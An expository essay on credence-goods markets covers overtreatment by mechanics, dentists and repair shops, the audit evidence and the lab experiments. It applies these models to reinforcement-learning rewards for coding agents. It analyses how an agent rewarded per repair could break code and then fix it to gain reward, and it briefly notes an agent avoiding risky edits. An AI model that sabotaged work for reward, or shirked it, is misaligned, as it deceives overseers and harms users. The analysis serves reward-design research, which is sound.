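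The other combinations of rules need different prices. With liability alone, the solution is to charge the same price for both repairs, so that the mechanic gains nothing by billing for the wrong part. In the example, competing mechanics would charge 4, making 2 on each gasket and losing 2 on each cooler. With both rules, the markup on a cooler can't be larger than the markup on a gasket.

The single price depends on commitment. Suppose each diagnosis costs the driver 1, and a rival garage opens that only fits gaskets and charges 2.50. A driver who tries the rival first, and goes to an ordinary garage only if the leak is major, pays 4.75 on average instead of 5. The ordinary garages then get only major leaks and must raise their price to 6. Drivers with major leaks also pay for two diagnoses. Equal markups avoid this because each price can stay close to its own cost.

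The proof also requires that customers know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. If another mechanic can fit a cooler for 5, prices of 4 and 8 give that mechanic markups of 2 and 3, and so a reason to overtreat. An expert who earns the same from either treatment has no financial reason to be honest, and the model simply assumes that such an expert chooses the right one.

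The expert's workload matters too. Many garages multiply a standard time for each job by a uniform hourly rate, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest may be a form of equal markup. This works if the mechanic is fully booked, because every hour spent on one car takes an hour from another. An idle mechanic gives up no other work, and so gains three times as much from a three-hour job as from a one-hour job.

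Chiu and Karni model garages like this, with an hourly price, a fixed running cost and queues of varying length. They find no fraud-free equilibrium (a stable outcome in which nobody gains by changing behavior). Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, finds that some cheating also persists when customers can pay to check a diagnosis. If experts were always honest, nobody would pay to check, and then cheating would be profitable. Equal markups therefore remove the motive for false diagnosis under particular conditions that real markets often don't meet.

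### What if the expert can cause the fault?

In all of these models, the customer's problem comes from chance. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, "a random move of nature" determines how serious it is, and the same is true in Kim's. In the experiment in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026), about 60 percent of the experts exaggerated mild problems, but the researchers had assigned the problems at random, so no expert could create one.

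The following extension does not appear in any of these papers. It adds one option to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's assumptions and uses simple arithmetic to work out what would be profitable, not what mechanics actually do.

Suppose the mechanic can damage a sound gasket during a routine service, at a cost of 1. Prices are 4 and 8, which give the equal markups that made diagnosis honest. The driver returns with a leak, and the mechanic correctly diagnoses a bad gasket, replaces it and charges 4. The repair costs the mechanic 2 and the sabotage cost 1, which leaves a profit of 1. Causing a major leak would be just as profitable if it also cost 1, because the markup is the same.

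The mechanic has complied with both rules, because the repair works and the driver can inspect the old part. A second opinion wouldn't help either, since any honest mechanic would agree that the gasket needs replacing. Equal markups fail because they only make the two repairs equally profitable. A mechanic who is deciding whether to cause a leak compares a repair with no repair, so what matters is how large the markup is. Causing a fault pays when

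rm > k

where m is the markup, r is the chance that the customer brings the fault back to the same mechanic, and k is the cost of causing it. If the driver chooses at random between two garages, r is one half and the expected gain falls to zero. A loyal customer is more profitable to sabotage. This is the general condition for repair bonuses again, with rm as the expected bonus, k as the cost and no chance of blame.

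Competition would remove a garage's motive to sell unnecessary repairs if it drove markups to zero, but the garage needs a markup to pay its rent. In Chiu and Karni's model, the running cost is the same whether or not the garage is busy, so every extra hour of work adds its full price to profit.

Even a markup of zero may not remove the incentive to cause faults, because the person who caused a fault can often repair it cheaply. Suppose a leak normally costs 2 to repair, but a mechanic who knows exactly where the damage is can repair it for 0.50. A mechanic who spends 1 to cause the leak and then charges 2 to repair it still gains 0.50.

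Limiting the number of paid repairs would help only partly. Emons (2010) finds that insurers can solve the problem of fraudulent physicians by paying for each service but limiting the quantity. If experts can cause faults, though, they can still profit from causing them up to the limit.

### A fixed maintenance fee

Suppose the driver instead pays the mechanic 5 a month to keep the cooler working, and the mechanic pays for any repairs. Causing a minor leak and fixing it would then cost the mechanic 3 and bring in nothing, so the mechanic no longer has a motive for sabotage.

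The fee also rewards neglect, because the mechanic earns the same 5 whether or not they repair a natural leak, and repairing it costs them 2 or 6. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss similar complaints about American health maintenance organizations, which charge members a fixed amount and are accused of providing cheap treatment to people who need expensive treatment.

If liability forces the mechanic to repair every leak, a fixed fee also gives the mechanic a reason to prevent leaks. Franc and Lesur similarly conclude, in *Systèmes de rémunération des médecins et incitations à la prévention*, that a fixed payment per patient encourages prevention because the doctor takes its long-term effects into account.

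Combining a monthly fee with a charge per repair can discourage both sabotage and neglect. In the example, the driver could pay a smaller monthly fee plus 2.50 for a gasket or 6.50 for a cooler. The mechanic then earns 0.50 for each natural leak repaired and loses 0.50 for each leak caused. Any markup between 0 and 1 works if it is the same for both repairs, because causing a leak costs the mechanic 1.

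The range of bonuses that reward repair without also rewarding damage shrinks as sabotage gets easier. A coding agent can break a routine with a single edit, so the range is almost empty. If the agent can also repair its own damage more easily than natural faults, there may be no safe bonus.

### Models where someone's care affects the fault

Economists have studied cases where a fault depends on how careful people are. *The Economics of Breakdowns, Checkups, and Cures* (Taylor, 1995) analyzes a durable good that can be healthy, diseased or failed. Only an expert can tell whether it is healthy or diseased, and treatment can restore it only before it fails. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain, the owner chooses how well to maintain the good, and poor maintenance makes a later disease more expensive to treat. If the expert charges a fixed price for treatment, the owner saves money by neglecting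 maintenance and the expert bears the extra cost of treatment.

Taylor considers two solutions. The expert can set the price after seeing how well the owner has maintained the good, or the two can sign a long-term agreement. If the agreement has the expert insure the owner against disease, it also removes the expert's reason to overtreat. By the same logic, it should remove any reason to cause disease, but Taylor's model doesn't cover that case because only the owner's care affects the good's condition.

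*Expert Incentives* (de Jaegher, 2007) contains the closest published model to a manufactured defect. In it, the expert's hidden effort affects whether a loss happens. In one example, a patient has no toothache but might need a root canal to prevent one. Half of such patients will never get a toothache, even without treatment. The other half certainly will if untreated, but careless treatment prevents it half the time and careful treatment three-quarters of the time. The patient can see whether the dentist does a root canal but not how carefully. Avoiding a toothache is worth 1 to the patient, while careless treatment costs the dentist ⅓ and careful treatment costs ½.

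If the patient pays ⅔ for a root canal only when no toothache follows, the dentist has a reason to be careful with patients who need the treatment. But the dentist can also carelessly treat a patient who doesn't need it, at a cost of ⅓, and be certain of collecting ⅔. To prevent this, the patient would have to pay the dentist ⅓ for honestly saying that no treatment is necessary. A flat fee of ⅓ for treatment, whatever the outcome, removes the temptation to treat healthy teeth, but the dentist then has no reason to be careful.

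| Arrangement | Patient's expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Payment for success, plus payment for honest advice not to treat | 0.46 |
| No dentist | 0.50 |
| Flat fee, careless treatment | 0.58 |

The patient does best with the flat fee, despite the careless work.

Rewarding the dentist for a correct warning would be worse. If a toothache follows the root canal, the patient knows the danger was real and may want to reward the dentist for spotting it. The dentist then gains by working carelessly, because a toothache would confirm the warning. A maintenance agent rewarded whenever a failure it predicted occurs would have the same incentive. However, the dentist can only fail to prevent a toothache that was already coming, and can't cause one in a healthy patient.

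Health economists use the term supplier-induced demand when doctors increase the demand for their own services. The review *Physician-Induced Demand* credits the idea to a 1974 paper by Evans and uses the definition in McGuire's *Physician agency* (2000), which says that a physician induces demand by influencing a patient to want care that the physician believes is not in the patient's best interests. McGuire says this influence changes the patient's preferences. The doctor persuades the patient to have more treatment but doesn't make the patient ill, so this is overtreatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use "supplier-induced demand" and "overtreatment" interchangeably.

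More treatment isn't always a sign of induced demand. *Physician agency and patient survival* reports that doctors gave more chemotherapy after a change in Medicare fees, and that this extended the median life expectancy of lung cancer patients by about 18 percent. If a coding agent repairs more defects after its designers add a repair bonus, it may likewise be fixing real problems that it used to leave unfixed.

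### How far does the comparison apply to AI agents?

The credence-goods model translates fairly directly into the terms of reinforcement learning:

| Market | Training |
|---|---|
| Expert | Policy |
| Customer | Grader, the part of the training system that assigns reward |
| Treatment | Action, such as an edit |
| Price | Reward |
| Cost of treatment | Extra turns, and reward lost or delayed |
| Liability | No reward unless the final tests pass |
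| Verifiability | A check of what the agent actually changed |

Under both rules, the billing company would reward the agent only when the final tests pass and would confirm that each claimed fix was a real edit. The agent that breaks and repairs the date routine would satisfy both, as does the mechanic with the damaged gasket. The company could also equalize markups by setting higher rewards for harder repairs, so that each brings the same net gain. This would discourage the agent from making a simple fix look difficult, but the agent would still have an incentive to sabotage the code whenever the net gain from a repair outweighed the downside of breaking something.

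The comparison is weaker in three respects.

**An agent doesn't set its own rewards.** In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts choose prices that give them no reason to cheat, because customers avoid experts who don't. An agent's rewards are set by its designer, and a grader can't switch to another agent. This makes cheating easier to explain than it is in a market. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2023) notes that overtreatment is hard to explain when experts set their own prices, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that several earlier models produce fraud only because their prices are fixed or restricted. However, a designer can choose any rewards, including a penalty for every new defect.

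A mechanic who loses money on every repair will close the garage, so customers' payments have to cover the mechanic's costs. A policy can't quit, so its designer can set the reward for repairs at zero or below. The policy may still avoid the work within an episode, as Cursor's Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits.

A fixed fee gives a mechanic a reason to accept the contract, but adding 5 to the reward of every attempt at a task has no effect in group-relative training, because every advantage stays the same. Removing the reward for each repair does discourage sabotage. A reward for each turn would affect training, but the effect would be harmful if it encouraged the agent to prolong the task.

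**Reward shapes a policy, but the policy need not reason about the reward.** The mechanic in the model uses the prices to calculate the most profitable choice and makes it. A policy may never discover a form of sabotage that would raise its reward, or may continue with one that lowers its reward because training hasn't yet corrected it. The economic model also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. When honesty and sabotage earn a policy the same reward, training favors neither, and a small difference elsewhere in the reward, such as a penalty for extra turns, can decide what the policy learns.

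Human experts also care about things other than money. In the experiment by Vranceanu and colleagues, about 5 percent of experts never lied, even when honesty cost them money. McGuire and Pauly (1991) modeled doctors who care strongly about reaching a particular income but little about earning more. McGuire later concluded that the evidence was against this target-income theory but showed that doctors pursue more than profit. A language model may also start with a tendency to be honest, learned from human text or earlier training. But if the reward consistently favors breaking and repairing, further training can weaken that tendency, and the training algorithm will keep reinforcing behavior that earns more reward, however much the model already receives.

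## How often do repairers and doctors sell unnecessary work, and do they cause faults?

Economic models can show when an expert would gain by cheating, but not how many experts cheat. Customers' bills don't show this either, because a bill for a new starter motor doesn't record whether the old one worked.

Economists and consumer groups use audit studies, in which researchers pose as customers with a known problem, or with none, and record what the expert recommends, does and charges. They need to know the condition of the car or patient beforehand. *Automobile Protection Association Auto Repair Investigation* (Greco and Iny, 2001) describes a test car called the "Mousetrap". Before each study, the association, a Canadian consumer group, replaced every part related to the planned repair with a new one or checked that it worked. The car then had a single fault that was easy to find and quick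 to fix, so replacing any of the other parts was unnecessary.

Audits measure unnecessary work better than they measure dishonesty. A mechanic who recommends a new starter motor for a car with a loose battery cable may be cheating or have misdiagnosed the problem.

### One patient and 180 dentists

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent the same man to 180 dentists chosen at random from the 865 in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of early decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel, which Swiss guidelines advise against filling. Four dentists working with the researchers examined him and independently agreed that he only needed to keep brushing well and have the patch checked in a year. He took the same X-ray to every visit, and a new X-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced.

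Fifty of the 180 dentists (28 percent) recommended at least one filling. They recommended one to six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Between them, they recommended filling at least 13 different teeth.

The researchers also varied how the patient presented himself. On half of the visits, he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the others, he wore cheap clothes, carried an old backpack and said he was a student on an internship. In each role, he told half of the dentists he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer, so they knew he would probably get a second opinion. The table gives the share of dentists who recommended a filling, with 45 visits in each cell.

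| | No mention of the website | Mentioned the website |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes | 38% | 27% |
| Expensive clothes | 20% | 27% |

When the patient didn't mention the website, dentists recommended unnecessary fillings less often if his clothes made him look richer, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is surprising, because a richer patient can more easily afford unnecessary fillings. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may treat people of their own social class better, or may be trying to win a patient who will spend more in the long run, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

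Mentioning the website had no statistically significant effect. In *Reveal it or conceal it*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers with a damaged memory to 103 repair shops in Germany and found much the same. Telling the shop about another expert's opinion did not make a successful repair more likely or lower the average price.

How busy a dentist was mattered more. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer a first appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest. Each extra day of waiting lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by about one percentage point, as the economic argument about idle mechanics predicts. A practice's general price level made no clear difference, perhaps because an idle dentist gains from even a small profit on a filling.

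Swiss law requires dentists to display their price level, but only 39 percent of the practices in the study did. Those that did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists who follow the display rule also tend to follow treatment guidelines, so displaying a price probably doesn't itself make a dentist more honest. Dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling, though the evidence for this is weaker.

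Some of the 50 dentists may have made honest mistakes, although the four dentists who worked with the researchers thought the diagnosis took almost no effort. Mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the patient's clothes affected the recommendations. But they could explain part of the link with waiting times, if less skilled dentists attract fewer patients and so have more free appointments. The study also covers only one patient in one region, and it shows only what dentists recommended, because he didn't have any of the fillings done.

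### Car garages

The economist Henry Schneider published the best-known audit of garages in 2012. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments on expert services, describes his 91 undercover visits with a car that had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing taillight. Schneider asked each garage for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price. Mechanics provided completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 percent of cases and missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80 percent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite the same study as showing that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The 30 percent figure may be lower because it counts visits rather than repairs.

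*Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives more detail on 40 garages. Schneider told each one that the car had sometimes failed to start, which should have led the mechanic to the loose battery cable, but only 27 found it. Eleven mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine, and ten recommended expensive and plainly unnecessary repairs, such as a new battery or starter motor. A garage that overlooks low coolant misses a chance to sell an honest repair, so much of this bad service probably came from carelessness rather than greed.

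On some visits, Schneider gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic. On others, he said he was moving away and had moving boxes in the back of the car. Garages charged him an average of $37.70 for the diagnosis when he said he wanted a regular mechanic and $59.75 when he said he was moving. But the quality of the diagnosis, the recommended repairs and their prices were about the same.

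*Auto Repair Fraud and Incompetence*, Jesilow and O'Brien's review of early garage audits, describes an older study with a different result. A woman asked garages to check her battery, and they cheated her more often when she said she was moving the next day.

Other tests with simple faults had similarly poor results:

- The Canadian association loosened the battery cable on two otherwise perfect cars and took them to 19 shops, according to CTV News' *Garages fail battery test*. Six shops found the cable and tightened it. Four didn't find the problem but did no unnecessary work, three recommended unnecessary work, and six did unnecessary work and charged for it.
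- For *Reader's Digest*, two travelers drove a newly overhauled car across the United States, disconnecting one wire before each stop. By Jesilow and O'Brien's account, 129 of 347 garages reconnected it at once for a reasonable price or nothing.
- In a Michigan investigation, eight of 35 new-car dealers found a defective spark plug wire, replaced it at a fair price and sold nothing unnecessary.
- In Wisconsin in 1974, four of 16 shops recognized that a car's front tires were unbalanced. The other 12 recommended unnecessary repairs costing between $13.95 and $88.75.

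False billing seems to be less common. A mechanic can excuse an unnecessary repair as a mistake or a precaution, but has more trouble explaining a charge for a repair that never took place. Rasch and Waibel looked for such charges in the German Automobile Association's tests of garages, and Kerschbamer and Sutter put the rate at 4.5 percent of the 134 garages. The rate was higher among garages in financial trouble, which may be under the same pressure as dentists with empty schedules, and among garages close to a highway exit, which see more one-time customers.

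People also do unnecessary repairs when nobody is cheating. Jesilow and O'Brien describe a program at the University of Alabama that inspected cars, let the owners choose where to have them repaired, and then inspected the cars again. In a sample of 6,075 repairs, 25 percent were unnecessary, and they accounted for 19 cents of every dollar spent. The garages knew about the second inspection, so they may have done extra work to be sure of passing. Owners who fixed their own cars often did unnecessary repairs too, and they had no reason to cheat themselves. It would therefore be wrong to count every unnecessary repair found in a garage audit as fraud.

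### When the customer knows less or someone else pays

Researchers can get closer to measuring dishonesty by keeping the problem the same and changing only what the expert believes about the customer. Balafoutas and co-authors did this with taxis in Athens in 2013. Three researchers took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, one after another. The first named the destination in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same thing in English. Devices recorded the route of all 348 rides.

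According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour and 11 percent charged more than the correct fare for the route. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers took longer detours with both passengers who didn't know the city, adding about 5 percent to a typical 13-kilometer trip. This cost the passenger less than one euro on average. Drivers overcharged the foreigner on 23 percent of rides and the Greek speakers on 6 percent, and the overcharged passengers paid about three euros extra. Taxi fares are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor would know them, and drivers seem to have cheated each passenger in the way that passenger was least able to notice.

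Even so, 77 percent of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, although the drivers could keep any extra money and would probably never see them again.

In a later experiment with 400 rides, passengers always asked for a receipt and sometimes added that their employer would pay. Drivers were about 17 percent more likely to overcharge the passengers who mentioned an employer, but did not take them on longer detours.

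Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) studied how insurance affects computer repairs. They damaged one memory module in each of several identical refurbished computers and took them to 61 repair shops, about a quarter of all those in Austria. The fault produced a clear error message, so any competent technician should have recognized it, but three shops said the computer was beyond repair. Some customers said they needed a bill, and others added that they needed it for their insurance. The average price was 70 euros when customers didn't mention insurance and 129 euros when they did.

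The university's IT department then checked what the shops had done to the computers. About a third of the price difference came from unnecessary parts or services, which appeared only when the customer had mentioned insurance. The other two-thirds came from billing for about 30 more minutes of work on average. The fault was the same in both groups and the researchers assigned shops to them at random, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the gap.

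The incentives were stronger in Chinese hospitals where doctors received a share of what patients spent at the hospital pharmacy. Gottschalk and colleagues recount that Currie and co-authors (2011, 2014) sent students to these doctors with the same invented flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64 percent of the ordinary patients, but only 39 percent of those who showed they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

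Information helped here but not in the Zurich study. Gottschalk and colleagues think this is because the advice about antibiotics and flu is simple and applies to everyone, while the need for a filling depends on the tooth. The remark may also have suggested that the patient didn't want antibiotics, so the 25-point drop doesn't measure greed alone.

Lu (2014), also working in China, separated the effect of doctors' own profit on prescribing from that of their concern for patients' finances. Some doctors believed that the patient would buy the drugs at their hospital, which would earn them a share of the money, and others that the patient would buy them elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions that were 43 percent more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while doctors who expected none wrote prescriptions of similar price for both groups.

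Profit isn't the only cause of bad care, though. In a large audit in India (Das et al., 2016), 70 percent of providers gave some unnecessary treatment, and the rate was high in both public and private practice.

### Evidence from medical payments

Audits usually involve at most a few hundred visits, but economists can study far more patients by looking at what doctors did when their income or fees changed. Gruber and Owings (1996) studied what happened when falling American birth rates in the 1970s left obstetricians with fewer deliveries. The doctors made up part of the lost income by performing more caesareans, which paid better than normal births. Another study found that caesarean rates changed with the difference in fees, though the fees had nothing to do with the mothers' medical needs.

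Baker (2010) examined records from 1999 to 2005 from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they bought their own scanners and could bill for the scans. This fits the theory that doctors create demand, but a doctor who expects to need more scans also has more reason to buy a scanner.

Researchers often test for supplier-induced demand by checking whether doctors give patients more treatment in areas with many doctors, where each doctor has fewer patients. The results conflict. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* contrasts a study in Taiwan, which found less induced demand where there were more doctors in a specialty, with one in Japan, which found that hospitals did more MRI scans when more of their neighbors owned scanners. The Zurich results help explain the conflict.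 The number of nearby dentists had no significant effect on recommendations, and it was a poor guide to how busy a dentist was, because waiting times varied widely in both crowded and uncrowded areas.

Unlike audits, payment records cover large numbers of real treatments but don't show what each patient needed. Extra treatment after a fee change may therefore be waste or, as with chemotherapy for lung cancer, may help patients. Domenighetti and co-authors (1993) partly avoided this problem by comparing patients with different levels of medical knowledge. Those with a doctor in the family were much less likely to have surgery, which suggests that well-informed people decline some operations that others accept. But doctors' relatives may also differ in other ways, including their health.

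### Do experts damage what they are paid to repair?

At least one dentist has damaged healthy teeth to justify treating them. In March 2022, a Wisconsin jury convicted Scott Charmoli of five counts of health care fraud and two of making false statements. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2022), trial evidence showed that he began pressing patients to have crowns, which are caps for damaged teeth, in 2015. Becker's Dental's *Wisconsin dentist found guilty of intentionally damaging patients' teeth* reports that he showed patients an X-ray of a healthy tooth and pointed to a spot that supposedly needed a crown. Once they agreed, he broke the tooth with his drill and sent pictures and X-rays of the damage to the insurance company. A court sentenced him to 54 months in prison, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in July 2022.

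This is a clear case of a manufactured defect. Charmoli had persuaded the patients to get crowns before he damaged their teeth, so he could have crowned healthy teeth, which would have been ordinary overtreatment. He broke the teeth to convince the insurers, who could look at X-rays and might have refused to pay for crowns on healthy teeth. Checking whether a repair is necessary deters experts from inventing problems, but it can also give them a reason to cause real ones.

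A single conviction doesn't show how common this is. This kind of fraud is hard to prove because the patient can't see the drilling and the dentist controls most of the evidence. The undercover tests of garages in Michigan, Wisconsin and elsewhere found unnecessary repairs and missed faults, but Jesilow and O'Brien's account of them includes no case of a mechanic deliberately breaking a part. Jackson and Schneider, in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, found that mechanics at an auto repair firm gamed a system of performance pay, but mechanics can do that in many ways without damaging a car.

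None of the audits described here appears to have counted new faults, and most could not have. The Zurich patient left before any dentist could drill. The Athens researchers measured routes and fares, and a taxi driver can't cause a passenger's need to travel.

The closest to a suitable study is an American test in which cars were inspected before and after repair. Researchers from the Johnson Environmental and Energy Center planted engine and suspension faults in cars and took them to 62 randomly chosen garages in six cities. Jesilow and O'Brien report that 39 percent of the cars came back with an unnecessary repair to the brakes, engine or suspension, meaning a repair to something that had passed the first inspection. Garages failed to fix the planted fault in 20 percent of the cars. The researchers estimated that more than half of the total repair cost of $3,163 was for unnecessary work.

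Even this design can't distinguish sabotage from the unnecessary replacement of a working part. If a mechanic breaks a good brake part and replaces it, the brakes pass both inspections and the bill shows a new part, so the researchers would count an unnecessary repair. The 39 percent may or may not include some deliberate damage. The inspection of the Austrian computers has the same limitation, because a component that a technician broke and then replaced would also look like an unnecessary replacement.

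| Study | What the researchers examined | How damage followed by repair would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich dentists | Recommendations and cost estimates | It could not appear, because no treatment took place |
| Austrian computer shops | Repaired computers and bills | As an unnecessary part |
| Johnson Center garages | Cars before and after repair | As an unnecessary repair |

To measure deliberate damage, researchers would have to mark the parts of a test car, ask the garage for everything it removed and examine those parts. If a new, working part came back broken, the garage probably broke it, though the researchers would need to know how often new parts fail by chance. They would also have to send the same car back later, because a mechanic who weakens a hose to win next month's business gains only if the customer returns, and so has no reason to do it to someone who is moving away.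 The customers who appeared to be regulars in Schneider's study would have been better targets, but the study included only one visit to each garage, so it couldn't detect new faults that developed later.

Testing doctors this way would be unethical, because the patient would have to undergo an unnecessary procedure. The Zurich researchers wouldn't even study undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without necessary care throughout the study.

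Experts can also create later work without meaning to. Gottschalk and colleagues note that a filling in a tooth like their patient's can raise the risk of later decay. Suppose a dentist sincerely recommends the filling, and a few years later the patient pays the same dentist to treat the decay it caused. The dentist has caused a fault and earned money for repairing it, as Charmoli did, but by mistake. Better training might stop this dentist, but it would not have stopped Charmoli, who knew the teeth were healthy.

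Bad repairs also create work, but often for another garage. A former president of Georgia's independent garage owners told a US Senate subcommittee that about 20 percent of his shop's brake jobs involved correcting or completing another garage's work. The first garage gained nothing from those second repairs.

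## Which market rules reduce it, and do they also work on language models?

Researchers have tested many ways to keep experts honest, but apparently never with experts who could cause the problems they treat. The evidence covers unnecessary work, inadequate work and false bills. Liability has worked best against these, both for people and for language models playing the same game. Letting customers check what the expert did has helped far less than economic theory predicts.

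### A laboratory market

In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published an experiment in which 936 students bought and sold treatments for imaginary problems. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds and received real money for the points they earned.

The game follows Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of the mechanic. Minor and major problems are equally likely. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one costs 6, the same as the gasket and the cooler. The customer sees both prices before deciding whether to trade. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the customer. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6 points for the round.

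The experiment had 16 versions, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the simplest version, none of these applied. A computer paired customers with sellers at random, and customers couldn't recognize a seller they had met before.

In theory, nobody should trade in that version, because sellers would give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average. Customers should pay no more than 3 for it, because a price of 4 would leave them with less than the 1.6 they get by not trading. But at a price of 3 the seller earns only 1, which is also less than 1.6. With either liability or verifiability added, every customer should trade and get the right treatment.

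The results without reputation or competition were quite different:

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Major problems undertreated | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Minor problems overcharged | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 7.77 | 6.44 | 7.46 |
| Seller's earnings per round | 2.69 | 3.44 | 2.58 | 3.10 |
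| Customer's earnings per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |

Liability worked nearly as well as theory predicts. Without it, customers earned about 1 point per round and would have earned more by never trading. They learned this slowly. Customers traded 57 percent of the time after a successful treatment and 32 percent after a failed one.

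The market with neither rule survived partly because some sellers were honest even when honesty cost them money. In that market, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability should work because sellers can post equal markups, which leave them nothing to gain from the wrong treatment. But sellers posted such prices only about 4 percent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and the customer would each earn 3 points on average. But they also reward undertreatment, because the seller makes 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

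Even with equal markups, sellers under verifiability gave the expensive treatment to 40 percent of customers with minor problems. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 points either way. A customer with a minor problem earns 6 points from the cheap treatment but 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore overtreat to make their earnings equal, without losing any points. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter think this dislike of inequality explains much of why equal markups failed to keep sellers honest.

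In their 2006 paper, Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested that mechanics should put replaced parts in the trunk of the car so that the driver can check the work. After the experiment, they concluded that this would not be an effective remedy.

### What liability costs

The average price was 0.7 points higher with liability than with neither rule, and sellers still overcharged three-quarters of the customers with minor problems. Even so, customers were better off because their problems were always solved.

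Liability is harder to enforce outside a laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain, and that a treatment may fail because of something the customer did. Experts may also be unsure of the diagnosis, and if they have to pay only when a treatment is insufficient, the safe choice is to give everyone the expensive one.

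In *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of uncertain diagnosis with 576 participants. Experts had to pay compensation if they gave the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem. When their diagnosis was right only 70 percent of the time, they chose the efficient treatment less often than when it was always right, and fewer customers entered the market. In another version, experts could pay for a more accurate diagnosis, but they spent less on it when customers had insurance.

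One solution is to penalize overtreatment as well. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a model by Chen and co-authors (2018) in which a penalty that depends on whether the expert did too much or too little can produce the efficient outcome. But someone then has to find out what the customer needed, which customers of mechanics and doctors usually don't know.

### Reputation and competition

Reputation gives an expert a reason to treat customers well so that they return. In some versions of the 2011 experiment, customers could recognize each seller and remember their own dealings with them, but couldn't see how other customers had fared. In markets with neither liability nor verifiability, this raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. It did not reduce undertreatment, which was 56 percent, so customers had become more trusting of sellers who were no better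 at solving their problems. Sellers' earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points per round, while customers' earnings did not improve.

In theory, this sort of reputation should have no effect. Everyone knows which round is last, so a seller has no reason to protect a reputation in that round. That removes the reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Public ratings may do more than private memory. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2019) found in *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media* that customers who correctly diagnosed their own computers didn't pay less for the repair. Erlei (2025) reports in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that online ratings improved outcomes in the published version of that experiment. But ratings may also lead a mechanic who finds a real major fault to recommend a smaller repair for fear of looking dishonest.

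Competition had a larger effect than reputation in the 2011 experiment, mainly on prices. When customers could compare the prices of all four sellers, prices fell by about two points and trade rose to 73 percent with neither rule. Sellers still undertreated 73 percent of major problems, and the market achieved only 13 percent of the possible gains. When liability was added, 99 percent of customers traded and the market achieved 92 percent of the gains. But sellers undercut each other so much that they earned 1.23 points per round, less than they would have earned by staying out, and real businesses would not keep that up for long.

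Competition also made verifiability somewhat useful. Verifiability achieved 16 percent of the possible gains alone, 34 percent with competition, and 46 percent with both competition and reputation. Undertreatment fell to 36 percent with all three, but overtreatment rose from 5 to 19 percent.

None of this would protect a customer from an expert who causes faults, since loyal customers are the most profitable to sabotage.

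### Second opinions

An expert who exaggerates a problem risks losing the customer to a more honest rival, so the prospect of a second opinion should discourage exaggeration. But the Zurich dentists were about as likely to recommend unnecessary fillings whether or not they knew the patient would get another opinion. In their test of German computer shops, Bindra and colleagues studied customers who already had another opinion.

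A competent technician could find the memory fault in less than ten minutes. Some customers said only that the computer wouldn't start. Others also reported a diagnosis from another shop, either that the computer had a hardware problem, which was true, or that it had a hardware problem that couldn't be repaired, which was false.

| What the customer said | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
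|---|---|---|
| The computer won't start | 76% | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| Another shop called it irreparable | 79% | €242 |

The differences in repair rates and the first price increase could easily be due to chance, but the increase to 242 euros probably isn't. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may expect customers on a second visit to accept whatever they are told, or may take the wrong diagnosis as a sign that the customer knows little about computers.

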